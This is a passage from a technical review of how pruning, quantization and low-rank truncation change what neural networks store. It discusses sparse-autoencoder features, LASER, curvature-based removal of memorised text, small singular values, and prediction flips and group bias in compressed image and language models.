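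Duan also partly checks the result about rare features. In both networks, under quantization and pruning alike, features that were active more often were less likely to survive. Duan did not train a second SAE, so shared starting weights cannot explain this. The pattern therefore seems real, at least for features active on more than 0.1% of tokens. Its size remains uncertain, because rarity had a modest effect compared with peak activation, and the very large gaps that Borobia and colleagues found may still come partly from features that hardly moved in training. The pattern also doesn't imply that rare facts survive, because recalling a fact may require several features, including frequent ones.

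Duan then pruned each network by magnitude until its perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit version, which took a sparsity of only about 17%. Of the features that failed to survive under at least one method, the fraction that failed under both (the Jaccard overlap) was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma.

In Gemma, pruning affected almost every feature that rounding did. Pruning affected 61.4% of the features and rounding 48.7%, so the overlap could be at most 48.7/61.4, or 0.79, and the measured overlap is about that high. If the two methods had affected features independently, the overlap would have been about 0.37.

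This suggests that neither method targets particular kinds of knowledge. If whether a feature survives depends mostly on its signal strength, adding random noise to the weights might degrade the same features, so a network with this noise would be a useful baseline here too.

### How pruning methods affect a frozen SAE

Gupte and colleagues derived a limit on how much worse a frozen SAE can become when pruning changes the activations it receives. They assume that the SAE is smooth, in the sense that if its input moves by some distance, its output moves by at most L times that distance. When pruning shifts an activation, the target that the SAE has to reproduce moves by the size of the shift, and the reconstruction moves by at most L times as much. In the worst case, the two movements are in opposite directions and their sizes add up. If E is the SAE's mean squared error on the original network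 and E′ is its error on the pruned one, their result can be written as

$$\sqrt{E'}\;\le\;\sqrt{E}+(1+L)\,\varepsilon$$

where ε² is the perturbation energy, the mean squared change in the activations. If √E is 2, L is 3 and ε is 0.5, then √E′ can be at most 4. The actual error could be much lower, because the formula allows for the worst case. A small perturbation energy guarantees a small increase in error, but a large one does not prove that the SAE has failed.

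The smoothness assumption holds for SAEs that use ReLU, but not for those that switch features on abruptly. With a TopK SAE, for example, a tiny change in the input can replace one active feature with another. For Gemma, Gupte and colleagues used SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collection, whose activation function, JumpReLU, also jumps from zero once a feature passes its threshold. For such SAEs, the formula is better treated as a rough guide.

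Gupte and colleagues tested four language models at 50% sparsity. They measured the share of variance that the SAE explains and whether researchers could still use its features to change what a classifier does. One test removes the features most associated with a category, such as book reviews, and checks whether a classifier gets worse at recognising that category but not others. Another removes features for a misleading cue, such as a person's gender in a dataset where most professors are men, and checks whether a classifier stops using the cue to predict profession. The table gives averages for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B. Higher is better for every measure except perturbation energy.

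| | Original | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation energy | 0 | 47.1 | 21.2 | 20.7 |
| Variance explained | 0.876 | 0.778 | 0.851 | 0.828 |
| Isolating a category | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |

Magnitude pruning did the most harm by a wide margin. It lowered the explained variance by only 11%, but lowered the score for isolating a category by 79%. An SAE can therefore still reconstruct most of the variance in a pruned network's activations after the SAE's features have stopped being useful for this kind of experiment. Gupte and colleagues claim that magnitude pruning was worst in every layer and on every measure, but their detailed results include exceptions, such as layer 22, where it had the best score for removing a misleading cue.

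Perturbation energy ranks the other two methods in the wrong order. SparseGPT had the lower energy, but Wanda did better on all three SAE measures in the table. SparseGPT also left the network better at predicting text, with a perplexity of 141 compared with 212 for Wanda. SparseGPT may do worse on the SAE measures because its adjustments to the surviving weights preserve what the layer does overall but shift the directions that the frozen SAE depends on.

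Averaged over all methods and measures, the middle layers degraded most. The pattern was clearest on the measure of removing a misleading cue, where magnitude pruning lowered the score by 57% in the middle layers, 34% in the early ones and 18% in the late ones. On some other measures, the late layers did slightly worse than the middle ones. Under magnitude pruning, the late layers' explained variance fell by 13% and their score for isolating a category fell by 83%.

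Gupte and colleagues blame damage passed on from the early layers, so they tried pruning those layers less. They set sparsity at 20% in the first layer, raised it gradually to 60% by the middle, and kept it there for the remaining layers, for an average of 50%. Perplexity fell from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. This supports the idea that damage to the early layers is particularly harmful, but they did not report whether the SAE scores also improved.

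An SAE can have low reconstruction error even on a network that hardly works. Borobia and colleagues applied one of Google's published SAEs to Gemma 3 1B. It left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original network and 2.4% after Wanda had removed half of the weights. They concluded that people could keep using the SAE on the pruned network, but that network's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020. Their own SAEs left less variance unexplained as more weights were removed, with 36.7% unexplained in the original Gemma 3 and 24.1% after Wanda had removed 60% of the weights. They suggest that pruning simplified the activations. This is not necessarily a good sign, because activations can become simpler when a network stops distinguishing between inputs.

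### What SAEs leave out

With a frozen SAE, researchers cannot tell whether compression destroyed a feature or moved it, because either way the SAE no longer detects it at its old location. Without retraining, later layers probably still read from the old location too, so the network may behave the same way in either case.

One way to check for this would be to fit a linear map that predicts the original network's activations from the compressed network's, as Liang and colleagues did, and apply the frozen SAE to the prediction. A feature that reappears was still present in the compressed network in a form that a linear map could recover. Training a new SAE doesn't solve the problem by itself. Borobia and colleagues match features by direction, so they count a feature as lost if its direction has changed too much. They can also wrongly match two features that point in similar directions but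 are active on different tokens.

SAEs also miss whatever they fail to reconstruct. On the original networks, Borobia and colleagues' SAEs left between 35.6% and 40.9% of the variance unexplained. If pruning destroyed something in that part of the activations, the feature survival rate could stay the same. The residual component is more complete because it compares all of a layer's activations, but it doesn't show what the missing part represents.

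Rare features are the hardest to assess. Duan's cutoff excluded 56% of the features in Gemma's dictionary and 83% of those in Pythia's, because they were active on no more than one token in a thousand. Lowering the cutoff would require much more text. A feature active once in 100,000 tokens would appear about five times in the 500,000 tokens Duan used for Gemma, too few to estimate a correlation reliably. A feature that responds only to the name of a small town or a little-known author could easily be that rare.

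## What the discarded weight directions store

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations, but researchers can also study the discarded weights directly. Low-rank truncation splits a weight matrix into a part to keep and a part to drop, both the same shape as the original. Researchers can therefore replace the original matrix with the dropped part, run the network, and examine its output.

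### Splitting a matrix into directions

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix W as a sum of components:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here v is a component's direction in the layer's input, u is its direction in the output, and σ is its singular value, which is never negative. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. Here is a small example:

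$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first component has a singular value of 4 and responds to the sum of the two inputs. The second has a singular value of 2 and responds to their difference. The squares of the singular values add up to the matrix's squared norm, the sum of its squared entries. Here that is 16 + 4 = 20, so the first component accounts for 80% of the squared norm.

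Suppose the two outputs are scores for two possible answers, and the higher score wins. For the input (3, 1) the full matrix gives (10, 6), and for (1, 3) it gives (6, 10). The first component alone gives (8, 8) for both inputs, so the answers tie. The second component alone gives (2, −2) and (−2, 2), which picks the same winners as the full matrix. Truncating to the first component would keep 80% of the squared norm but remove the entire difference between the two scores.

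Truncation does produce the closest possible matrix with that number of components. But a matrix can be close to the original and still give very different outputs on the inputs that actually occur. If we drop some of the components, the perturbation energy is

$$\varepsilon^2=\sum_{\text{dropped } i}\sigma_i^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i^{\top}x)^2\big]$$

where the last factor is the mean square of the input along the direction v. Truncation looks only at σ, much as magnitude pruning looks only at the weights and ignores the size of their inputs.

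### Better answers after dropping small components

In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found that language models sometimes answered more questions correctly after small components were removed from a weight matrix. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), truncates one matrix and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. They concentrated on the feed-forward part of each transformer layer, which processes each token separately and has an input matrix and an output matrix. For each model and dataset, they tried every layer, kept between 1% and 90% of the components, and chose the combination that did best on 20% of the questions. The table gives percent accuracy on the other 80% for GPT-J, which has six billion weights, and Llama 2, which has seven billion. Layers are numbered from 0, so the last is 27 in GPT-J and 31 in Llama 2.

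| Task | GPT-J | Layer cut, share kept | Llama 2 | Layer cut, share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 13.1 → 24.0 | 27, 1% | 35.6 → 37.6 | 28, 5% |
| WikidataQA (facts) | 51.8 → 65.9 | 27, 1% | 59.5 → 62.0 | 27, 1% |
| HotPotQA (questions with long answers) | 19.6 → 19.5 | 27, 10% | 16.5 → 17.2 | 27, 20% |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 50.2 → 56.2 | 24, 1% | 59.3 → 64.5 | 30, 20% |
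| Gender from a biography | 70.9 → 97.5 | 14, 1% | 75.5 → 88.4 | 24, 1% |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 37.1 → 38.3 | 26, 1% | 44.8 → 63.4 | 28, 1% |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 54.9 → 55.6 | 7, 80% | 50.5 → 56.2 | 30, 5% |

The effect depends heavily on the layer. On CounterFact, truncating the feed-forward matrices in GPT-J's early layers did harm, and improvements began only around layer 20. The best layer also varied by task, so no single cut helped with everything, and finding the right one took labelled questions for each task. *Compress to Impress* (2025) shortens the search by calculating how the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, would change if each singular value changed slightly. It then picks the matrices where shrinking the twenty smallest singular values looks most helpful.

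Some of the gains may have little to do with knowledge. When GPT-J was tested on identifying someone's gender from a biography, an answer counted as correct if the model gave the right word, "male" or "female", a higher probability than the other. Truncation raised its accuracy by 26.6 points, but also raised its loss on the correct label from 3.86 to 4.20. The truncated network therefore ranked the correct label above the other more often, even though it gave that label less probability on average. This could happen if truncation mainly corrected a bias towards one of the two words.

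This explanation doesn't work for CounterFact, where the network had to produce the exact word. For most of the questions that GPT-J got right only after truncation, its earlier answer was a word like "the" or "of". The gains were largest for facts that appeared rarely in its training data.

To find out what the small components contributed, Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-J on these questions with only those components in place. The network tended to name the wrong thing of the right kind, such as the wrong language for someone's mother tongue, or to give a very common word. As the researchers put the larger components back, its answers shifted towards common words. They suggest that the matrix holds several conflicting answers, and that the conflict leads the network to produce a generic word.

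But the rest of the network was still running normally in this experiment. The other layers could have produced an answer of the right kind, with the small components only pushing it towards the wrong member of that kind. Removing the layer completely could also give better results than leaving it whole, though worse than truncating it, so the other layers must already have contained many of the correct answers. Setting the smallest individual weights to zero in the late feed-forward layers produced a similar gain, which means that the benefit isn't specific to small singular directions.

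### Common words are also knowledge

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, applied LASER to Pythia-1B, another language model. Given the prompt "Madrid is located in", the original network gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. After truncation, the probabilities were 0.027 for "the" and 0.300 for "Spain".

They think this happens because feed-forward layers tend to learn which word usually follows the current one, while attention, the part of a transformer that carries information between tokens, searches the earlier text for an answer. To test this, they trained a small two-layer transformer on strings of characters. After a certain trigger character, the next token was a fixed filler token half the time, and otherwise a character that could be inferred from earlier in the string. The trained network predicted the filler about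 half the time, matching the training data. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, the network gave the character inferred from the string a probability of about 0.98.

The filler rule was true of the training data, and a network without it would predict that data badly. It was "noise" only because the researchers called it that. The same applies to predicting "the" after "Madrid is located in", since many sentences continue with "the centre of Spain". Sharma and colleagues' measurements fit this interpretation. GPT-J's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 4.8 to 5.0 when they truncated input matrices and to 4.9 when they truncated output matrices. LASER seems to have removed some accurate knowledge about word order, which made the network slightly worse at the text prediction it was trained for and better at a test that accepts only "Spain".

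### Ordering weight directions by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead sorted weight directions by the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along a direction. They averaged this curvature over a large sample of text.

Averaging curvature over many examples greatly lowers it for directions that the network uses for only a few of them. Suppose a network uses one direction for grammar, with a curvature of 1 on each of 10,000 passages. It uses another to recite a single passage, with a curvature of 100 on that passage and zero on the rest. The average curvatures are 1 and 0.01. Earlier studies found that the loss is sharply curved around individual memorised examples. Merullo and colleagues argue that the sharp directions differ from example to example, so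 they look flat in the average.

Calculating the full curvature of a large network is impractical, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For each matrix it needs two tables, which they collected from about 20 million tokens. One is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, the same Σ that appears in the perturbation energy. The other is the second-moment matrix of the gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each of the matrix's outputs changed slightly. They then found the main directions of each table and wrote the weight matrix as

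$$W=\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}$$

The vector v is a main direction of the inputs, with mean square μ, and u is a main direction of the gradients, with mean square λ. The curvature of each pair is approximately λμ. The method keeps the pairs with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total, and sets C to zero for the others. For example, if the two values of λ are 10 and 1 and the two values of μ are 5 and 1, the four products are 50, 10, 5 and 1. The first is 76% of the total, so the method would keep only that pair. The size of C doesn't affect the choice, so even a large component is removed if the loss is flat along it.

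Merullo and colleagues edited two feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data is public. They tested it on passages it had been able to recite, meaning that when given 64 tokens it produced the next 48 exactly. After the edit, the share it recited fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and on a separate set of famous quotations it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit also did some general damage. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on different kinds of task.

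| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts recalled from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The loss in mathematics was narrow. Accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% on a set of difficult maths questions but stayed at about 26% on computer science questions from the same benchmark. In one word problem, the edited network wrote out the same reasoning as the original and found the right numbers, but it added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

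To connect these losses to the components they had removed, they measured how strongly the activations for each task lay along directions of high and low curvature. In layer 22, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature was 23% more active on memorised text than on other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature was 26% more active on the other text. In the layers they edited, memorised text activated the low-curvature half about 1.6 times as strongly as questions that came with a supporting fact. Simple sums were closer to memorised text on this measure, and the edit reduced performance on them more. The order of the tasks therefore agrees with the theory, but the comparison covers only four tasks. Activity along a direction also doesn't prove that the network uses it for the task, and because the edit removed all the low-curvature components together, it doesn't show which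 of them did the arithmetic.

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original on the chief executives of companies, but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries. (The ranking by frequency is rough, since it comes from an earlier model with different training data.) LASER, by contrast, improved accuracy most on rare facts. One possible reason is that GPT-J's late layers favored common words over facts stored in other layers, so cutting one of the late layers allowed the model to give the correct answer. The cuts to OLMo-2 may have damaged the stored facts themselves.

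Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images. It could learn these labels only by memorising them. Before the edit, the classifier gave the random label for 81.6% of those images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. So low-curvature directions can hold wrong labels in one network and the names of chief executives in another. Low curvature suggests that few examples depend on a direction, whether or not the network learned something true from them.

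Ordering the directions by singular value also finds memorised text. When the researchers truncated the 7-billion-weight network this way, it reproduced 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations, almost the same as with curvature. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a smaller model, where 27.7% of the quotations survived, compared with 39.6% with singular value. In both cases the researchers used memorised passages to choose the layers and settings, so the ordering alone didn't determine where to cut.

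They don't claim to have erased the text. Changing the position of the prompt roughly doubled the average length of text the edited network recited, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and they expect that further training could recover more of it. They also acknowledge that some flat directions may be used for precise calculation rather than memorising.

### Small components that a network depends on

If small components were mostly trivial, keeping most of a matrix's squared norm should keep most of its function. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Yongzhong Xu (2025) tested this on very small transformers, with 315,000 to 2.2 million weights, trained to calculate x + y, xy and x² + y² modulo 97 (the remainder after dividing by 97). Guessing is about 1% accurate, and all the trained networks averaged above 97%.

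Xu truncated the change that training had made to each matrix in the shared body of the network, then added the result back to the starting weights. Fifty components per matrix captured about 88% of the squared norm of the change, but accuracy was still at chance. Accuracy began to recover only at about 80 to 100 components.

This result varies widely. In one place Xu gives the average accuracy with 64 components as about 1%, but the detailed results range from 3% to 87%. Much of the variation comes from weight decay, a penalty in training that pulls weights towards zero. With 64 components, the smallest network reached 67% accuracy after training with weak weight decay but only 3.5% with strong weight decay. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the singular values alone, because they were distributed in nearly the same way in both networks, with about half of the components making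 up 90% of the squared norm.

Xu truncated all the matrices at once, so their errors could combine. Truncating each matrix separately may also destroy the way they work together. To look for this, Xu saved the weights throughout training, treated all of them as one long list, and found the main directions in which the list had moved. Five of these directions were enough to restore 93% to 99% of the original accuracy, so the change was simple only when Xu treated the matrices together. This isn't a practical way to make a network smaller, because each direction contains a number for every weight. Xu also warns that modular arithmetic may be a special case and that language models may behave differently.

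Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found a milder form of the same effect in the 410-million-weight version of Pythia. They sorted the singular values of each matrix by size, divided them into ten equal groups, and removed one group at a time from all matrices of the same type. Removing the largest tenth always did a lot of harm. In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a group from the middle.

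A very small singular value can itself be the result of learning. Staats and colleagues compared trained matrices with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the range of singular values in a large random matrix. For an m by n matrix with m no larger than n, that range is

$$\tilde\sigma\left(1-\sqrt{m/n}\right)\;\;\text{to}\;\;\tilde\sigma\left(1+\sqrt{m/n}\right)$$

where the factor in front depends on the spread of the weights. If the matrix is four times as long as it is wide, the range is 0.5 to 1.5 times that factor. A value of 0.1 would be far outside it, which suggests that training pushed the value down. The network would then have learned to pass on only a little of the input along that direction, and setting the value to zero would remove that too. Staats and colleagues found that unusually small values often belonged to directions that lined up with the main directions of the layer's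 activations. If the activations along such a direction are large, even a small singular value can have a considerable effect on the output.

They offer an explanation for why LASER could remove small components without harm. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, by training it further on yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, while removing it afterwards caused a sharp drop. They conclude that small singular values become important mainly during fine-tuning, and warn that removing them could undo a model's safety training. But fine-tuning can repair the damage from a cut made before it, so the difference might reflect that repair more than any change in what the small components store. Small components also mattered in their results for Pythia, which they had not fine-tuned. The warning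 about safety training is an extrapolation, since they tested question answering.

Even directions that training never changed, and that look like random noise, can be essential to a network. In another experiment, Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, and it reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they removed small singular values from those two layers until 80% of the total was gone, accuracy fell to chance. The same treatment lowered a fully trained network's accuracy only from 53.5% to 50%. The later layers of the frozen network had learned to rely on details of a random signal.

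### Small weights and hard tasks

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) make a related claim about individual weights. They hypothesize that small weights hold knowledge a language model needs for difficult tasks, and that magnitude pruning therefore does damage sooner on harder tasks. The name refers to the parts of the human genome that biologists once dismissed as useless.

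They varied the difficulty by, for example, giving the model fewer worked examples, more answer options, or no source text. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they could remove 14% of Vicuna-7B's weights without reducing accuracy if the prompt included five worked examples, but the same pruning reduced accuracy if it included none. The model also tolerated pruning better when they supplied text containing the answers to trivia questions than when it had to answer from memory. This fits what Merullo and colleagues found about low-curvature directions.

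However, the way damage is measured partly favours this conclusion. Yin and colleagues divide the loss in accuracy by the original accuracy, so a two-point loss counts as 2.5% for a model that started at 80% and 5% for one that started at 40%. On multiple-choice tests, a model that scores 60% on questions with two options can lose only a sixth of its score before it is guessing, while one that scores 50% on questions with four options can lose half. Difficulty also can't fully explain the damage, since the curvature edit reduced performance on two-digit sums but spared much harder logical problems.

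Their experiment on recovery is stronger evidence that small weights store something. They pruned RoBERTa, another language model, before fine-tuning it, and let the pruned weights grow back during fine-tuning. The model still did worse than one that had kept its small weights. In a third version, they kept the small weights but didn't let fine-tuning change them. Even with 70% of its weights frozen, the model did as well on the harder tasks as one with no frozen weights. The values that the small weights already had therefore mattered more than the freedom to adjust them.

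Yin and colleagues report that quantization doesn't show the same pattern. They measured how consistently performance declined as compression increased, on a scale where 1 means performance never improved. Pruning scored between 0.975 and 1 at every level of difficulty, and quantization scored lower. But quantization's score rose with difficulty too, from 0.32 when the trivia questions came with a short source text to 0.80 when they came with none, so the contrast between the two methods may be smaller than they suggest. They also found that low-rank compression behaved more like pruning than quantization.

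### Why size, curvature and usefulness disagree

These results can all be correct, because the size of a component, its curvature and its usefulness for a task are different things. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) estimates how the loss responds to changes in singular values by using their curvatures, and *Compress to Impress* uses the slope of the loss. Together they give

$$\Delta L\approx\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\delta_i H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

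where δ is the change in a singular value, g is the slope and H holds the curvatures. Removing a component means setting its δ to −σ. If the slope is zero, removing one component costs ½σ²H, so size and curvature both matter. A component with σ = 4 and H = 0.01 costs 0.08. Another with σ = 1 and H = 1 costs 0.5, over six times as much, and truncation would remove that one first.

The slope explains how a cut can improve a network. Training drives the slope of the average loss on the training text close to zero, so removing a component should usually make that loss worse, as it did for GPT-J. But a network trained to predict ordinary text hasn't minimized its loss on questions about capitals or mother tongues, so the slope for those questions can be far from zero, and shrinking a component can help. The formula is reliable only for small changes, though, and dropping 99% of a matrix's components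 is a large one.

The values of H, like the perturbation energy, depend on the sample text. If the text contains few questions about chief executives, the directions that store the executives' names will look flat.

When i and j differ, H describes how the effects of two cuts combine. If this value is 0.09 for the two components in the example, removing both raises the loss by 0.58 + 0.36 = 0.94. If it is −0.09, removing both raises the loss by only 0.22, which is less than removing the second one alone. The same kind of term links components in different matrices, but methods that truncate each matrix separately ignore it. Xu's small networks appear to be an extreme case, in which the matrices were so closely coordinated that cutting them separately ruined the networks. Sharma and colleagues avoided most of this problem by cutting only one matrix.

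How a cut is spread over the layers matters for the same reasons, but a good spread is hard to find. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) searched for how many components to keep in each layer of five Qwen3 language models, and reports large improvements over keeping the same share in every layer. For Mistral-7B, however, three other search methods gave perplexities of 14.4, 14.5 and 16.3, compared with 14.5 for a uniform cut.

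## Which individual predictions change

Compression can change many of a network's answers without changing its accuracy, because gains on some inputs cancel losses on others. Suppose a network answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, it gets 60 of those 700 wrong but 60 of the other 300 right. Its accuracy is still 70%, although 120 answers have switched between right and wrong.

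Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, calculate how much a network's answers can change under compression while its accuracy stays the same. If the original and compressed networks both have accuracy a, the share of questions that both get right can be anywhere from 2a − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to a. At 60% accuracy, both might be right on only 20% of the questions, so 80% of the answers would have switched between right and wrong. At 95% accuracy, both must be right on at least 90%, so at most 10% can have switched.

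### Comparing groups of networks

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for the images on which pruning changes the prediction. For each of three datasets, ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CelebA (celebrity photographs), they trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 more at each of several levels of sparsity. They then took the label that each group predicted most often for each image. An image is a pruning identified exemplar (PIE) if a pruned group's most common label differs from the unpruned group's, so PIEs can be found without knowing the correct labels.

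The researchers compared groups of networks because two unpruned networks that start from different random weights already disagree about many images. Comparing a single unpruned network with a single pruned one wouldn't show which disagreements came from pruning. The most common label among 30 networks depends much less on random variation in any one training run.

Suppose 18 of the 30 original networks label a photograph "heron" and 12 label it "crane", while 13 of the 30 pruned networks choose "heron" and 17 "crane". The photograph is a PIE because the most common label has changed, even though only five fewer networks choose "heron". A difference this small could easily be due to chance. If pruning had no effect and every network were equally likely to choose either label, the number choosing "heron" would differ by at least five between two groups of 30 about a quarter of the time.

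The rule can also miss large changes. If all 30 original networks and 16 of the pruned ones choose "heron", the photograph is not a PIE, even though 14 fewer pruned networks choose that label. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) therefore added a score that sums the differences between the groups over all labels. The score is 28 for this photograph and 10 for the first.

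The researchers removed small weights gradually during training, while the rest of the network went on learning, so the pruned networks are not compressed copies of the unpruned ones. A PIE is therefore an example that networks tend to get wrong when they are trained to become sparse. Pruning a finished network may cause different errors.

### How many changes come from pruning

The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, whose test set has 50,000 images. The last column shows how many of the 1,000 classes had a change in accuracy significantly larger or smaller than the average.

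| Compression | Accuracy | PIEs | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 2,019 | 58 |
| 8-bit weights (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 2,093 | 119 |

At 90% sparsity, about 10% of the ImageNet test images were PIEs, compared with 2% for CIFAR-10 and 16% for CelebA.

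The 16-bit row may show roughly how many PIEs arise by chance. Rounding weights from 32 bits to 16 should hardly change a network's predictions, yet it produced more PIEs than 30% sparsity did. The most likely explanation is that the rounded networks came from separate training runs. If so, about 2,000 PIEs would appear even between two groups of unpruned networks. Pruning would then have no visible effect on the count at 30% sparsity and a small effect at 50%, but would add about 3,100 PIEs at 90%.

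The class counts need a similar correction. For each network, Hooker and colleagues subtracted overall accuracy from accuracy on each class, then tested whether pruning changed the average difference across networks. If overall accuracy falls from 77% to 73% and accuracy on canoes falls from 80% to 70%, canoes go from three points above the average to three points below it. With 1,000 classes and a 5% threshold for significance, about 50 would pass by chance. The 68 classes that passed at 30% sparsity are weak evidence that pruning affects classes unevenly, but the 637 at 90% are strong evidence. Some of those classes improved relative to the average, though the typical loss was larger than the typical gain. On CIFAR-10, no more than two of the ten classes passed at any sparsity.

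### Mislabelled or rare

PIEs are hard even for unpruned networks. Unpruned ImageNet networks correctly classified 39.8% of the PIEs found at 90% sparsity, compared with 81.2% of the other images. Part of this gap follows from the definition of a PIE, because a borderline image can become one much more easily than an image on which all 30 networks agree. The unpruned networks correctly classified only 26.2% of the PIEs found at 30% sparsity. Light pruning therefore seems to change mostly predictions that were usually already wrong, while heavier pruning affects more of the images that the networks could classify.

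To find out what made these images hard, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 ImageNet images. About half were PIEs, and the volunteers didn't know which. The categories overlap, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Description | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, or image insufficient to support it | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects, so several labels might fit | 59.2% | 39.5% |
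| Requires a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Abstract version of the object, such as a cartoon | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted | 13.7% | 14.4% |

About 80% of the PIEs had an adequate label, and more than 40% required fine distinctions, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab. A network that can no longer make such a distinction has lost knowledge. Other changes in prediction matter less. If a PIE has the wrong label, the pruned networks lose nothing by no longer predicting it, and their new answer may even be right. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, switching from one label to the other isn't much of a loss either.

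The percentages don't show how much of the loss is real. The published summary doesn't give the share of PIEs that had a correct label and only one object, or how often the unpruned networks classified those images correctly and the pruned ones did not. Only images that meet all these conditions would count as lost knowledge. An image also counts as a PIE if pruning switches it from one wrong label to another.

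An experiment with distorted photographs gives better evidence that some of the loss is real. Pruning to 90% sparsity lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by about 4 points. On images with random specks added (impulse noise), it lowered accuracy by 17 points, from 42.2% to 25.3%. The distorted images have the same labels as the ordinary ones, so bad labels can't explain why the loss was four times as large. The unpruned networks were better at recognising objects under conditions that were rare in their training images. This would also fit the finding that pruning removes high-order interactions first, if those interactions matter mostly on difficult images.

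*Prune Responsibly* (2020) reports that networks gradually lose the ability to ignore properties such as an object's angle as pruning reduces their capacity. This offers another explanation for why predictions get worse on some correctly labelled images. A class whose members appear at many angles could lose more accuracy than others, even if it is common in the training data.

### Under-represented groups in photographs of faces

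CelebA labels its photographs by sex and age as well as hair colour, so researchers can check whether pruning harms rare groups. In a 2020 paper, Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers to predict whether a person was blond. At 95% sparsity, average accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table gives error rates before and after pruning, calculated from the relative changes in the paper. "Women" means everyone CelebA does not label male.

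| Error | Men | Women | Young | Not young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 2.4 → 3.0% | 7.2 → 8.9% | 5.2 → 6.2% | 5.7 → 7.8% |
| Non-blond person labelled blond | 0.9 → 1.4% | 4.1 → 4.4% | 2.6 → 2.7% | 3.2 → 4.3% |
| Blond person labelled non-blond | 62.7 → 67.9% | 19.1 → 26.8% | 21.4 → 28.6% | 24.5 → 33.1% |

Hooker and her coauthors emphasise the second row, where the error rate rose by 50% for men and 6% for women. They connect this with the rarity of blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. But the errors in that row concern men who are not blond, a much larger group. The third row covers the blond men, and there the increase was smaller for men than for women. The unpruned networks already missed almost two-thirds of the blond men, so they had little ability to lose. The results therefore don't show that pruning did the most additional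 harm to the rarest group.

The case is stronger for age, with errors rising by 36% for people not labelled young and by 21% for young people. The gap was wider among men, where the error rate rose from 2.5% to 3.7% for older men and from 2.3% to 2.5% for younger men. A loss confined to a small group hardly changes the average, as with the rare unit in the ten-unit layer. Attributes that were rare in the training data also appeared more often among the images whose predictions changed.

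Later work suggests that such effects depend on how much of the network is pruned. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) examined networks at sparsities from 80% to 99.5%. According to a survey, *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications* (2024), a study over that range found no significant loss of fairness up to 95% sparsity, and significantly more bias beyond it.

### Answers that flip in language models

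Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared language models with their own compressed versions, so differences between separate training runs did not affect the results. They called an answer a flip if it changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They tested six ways of quantizing Llama 2 and Yi chat models on seven sets of questions. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. One 8-bit method caused almost no flips. As they pruned Llama 2 13B with Wanda or removed its last layers, flips increased steadily while accuracy hardly changed.

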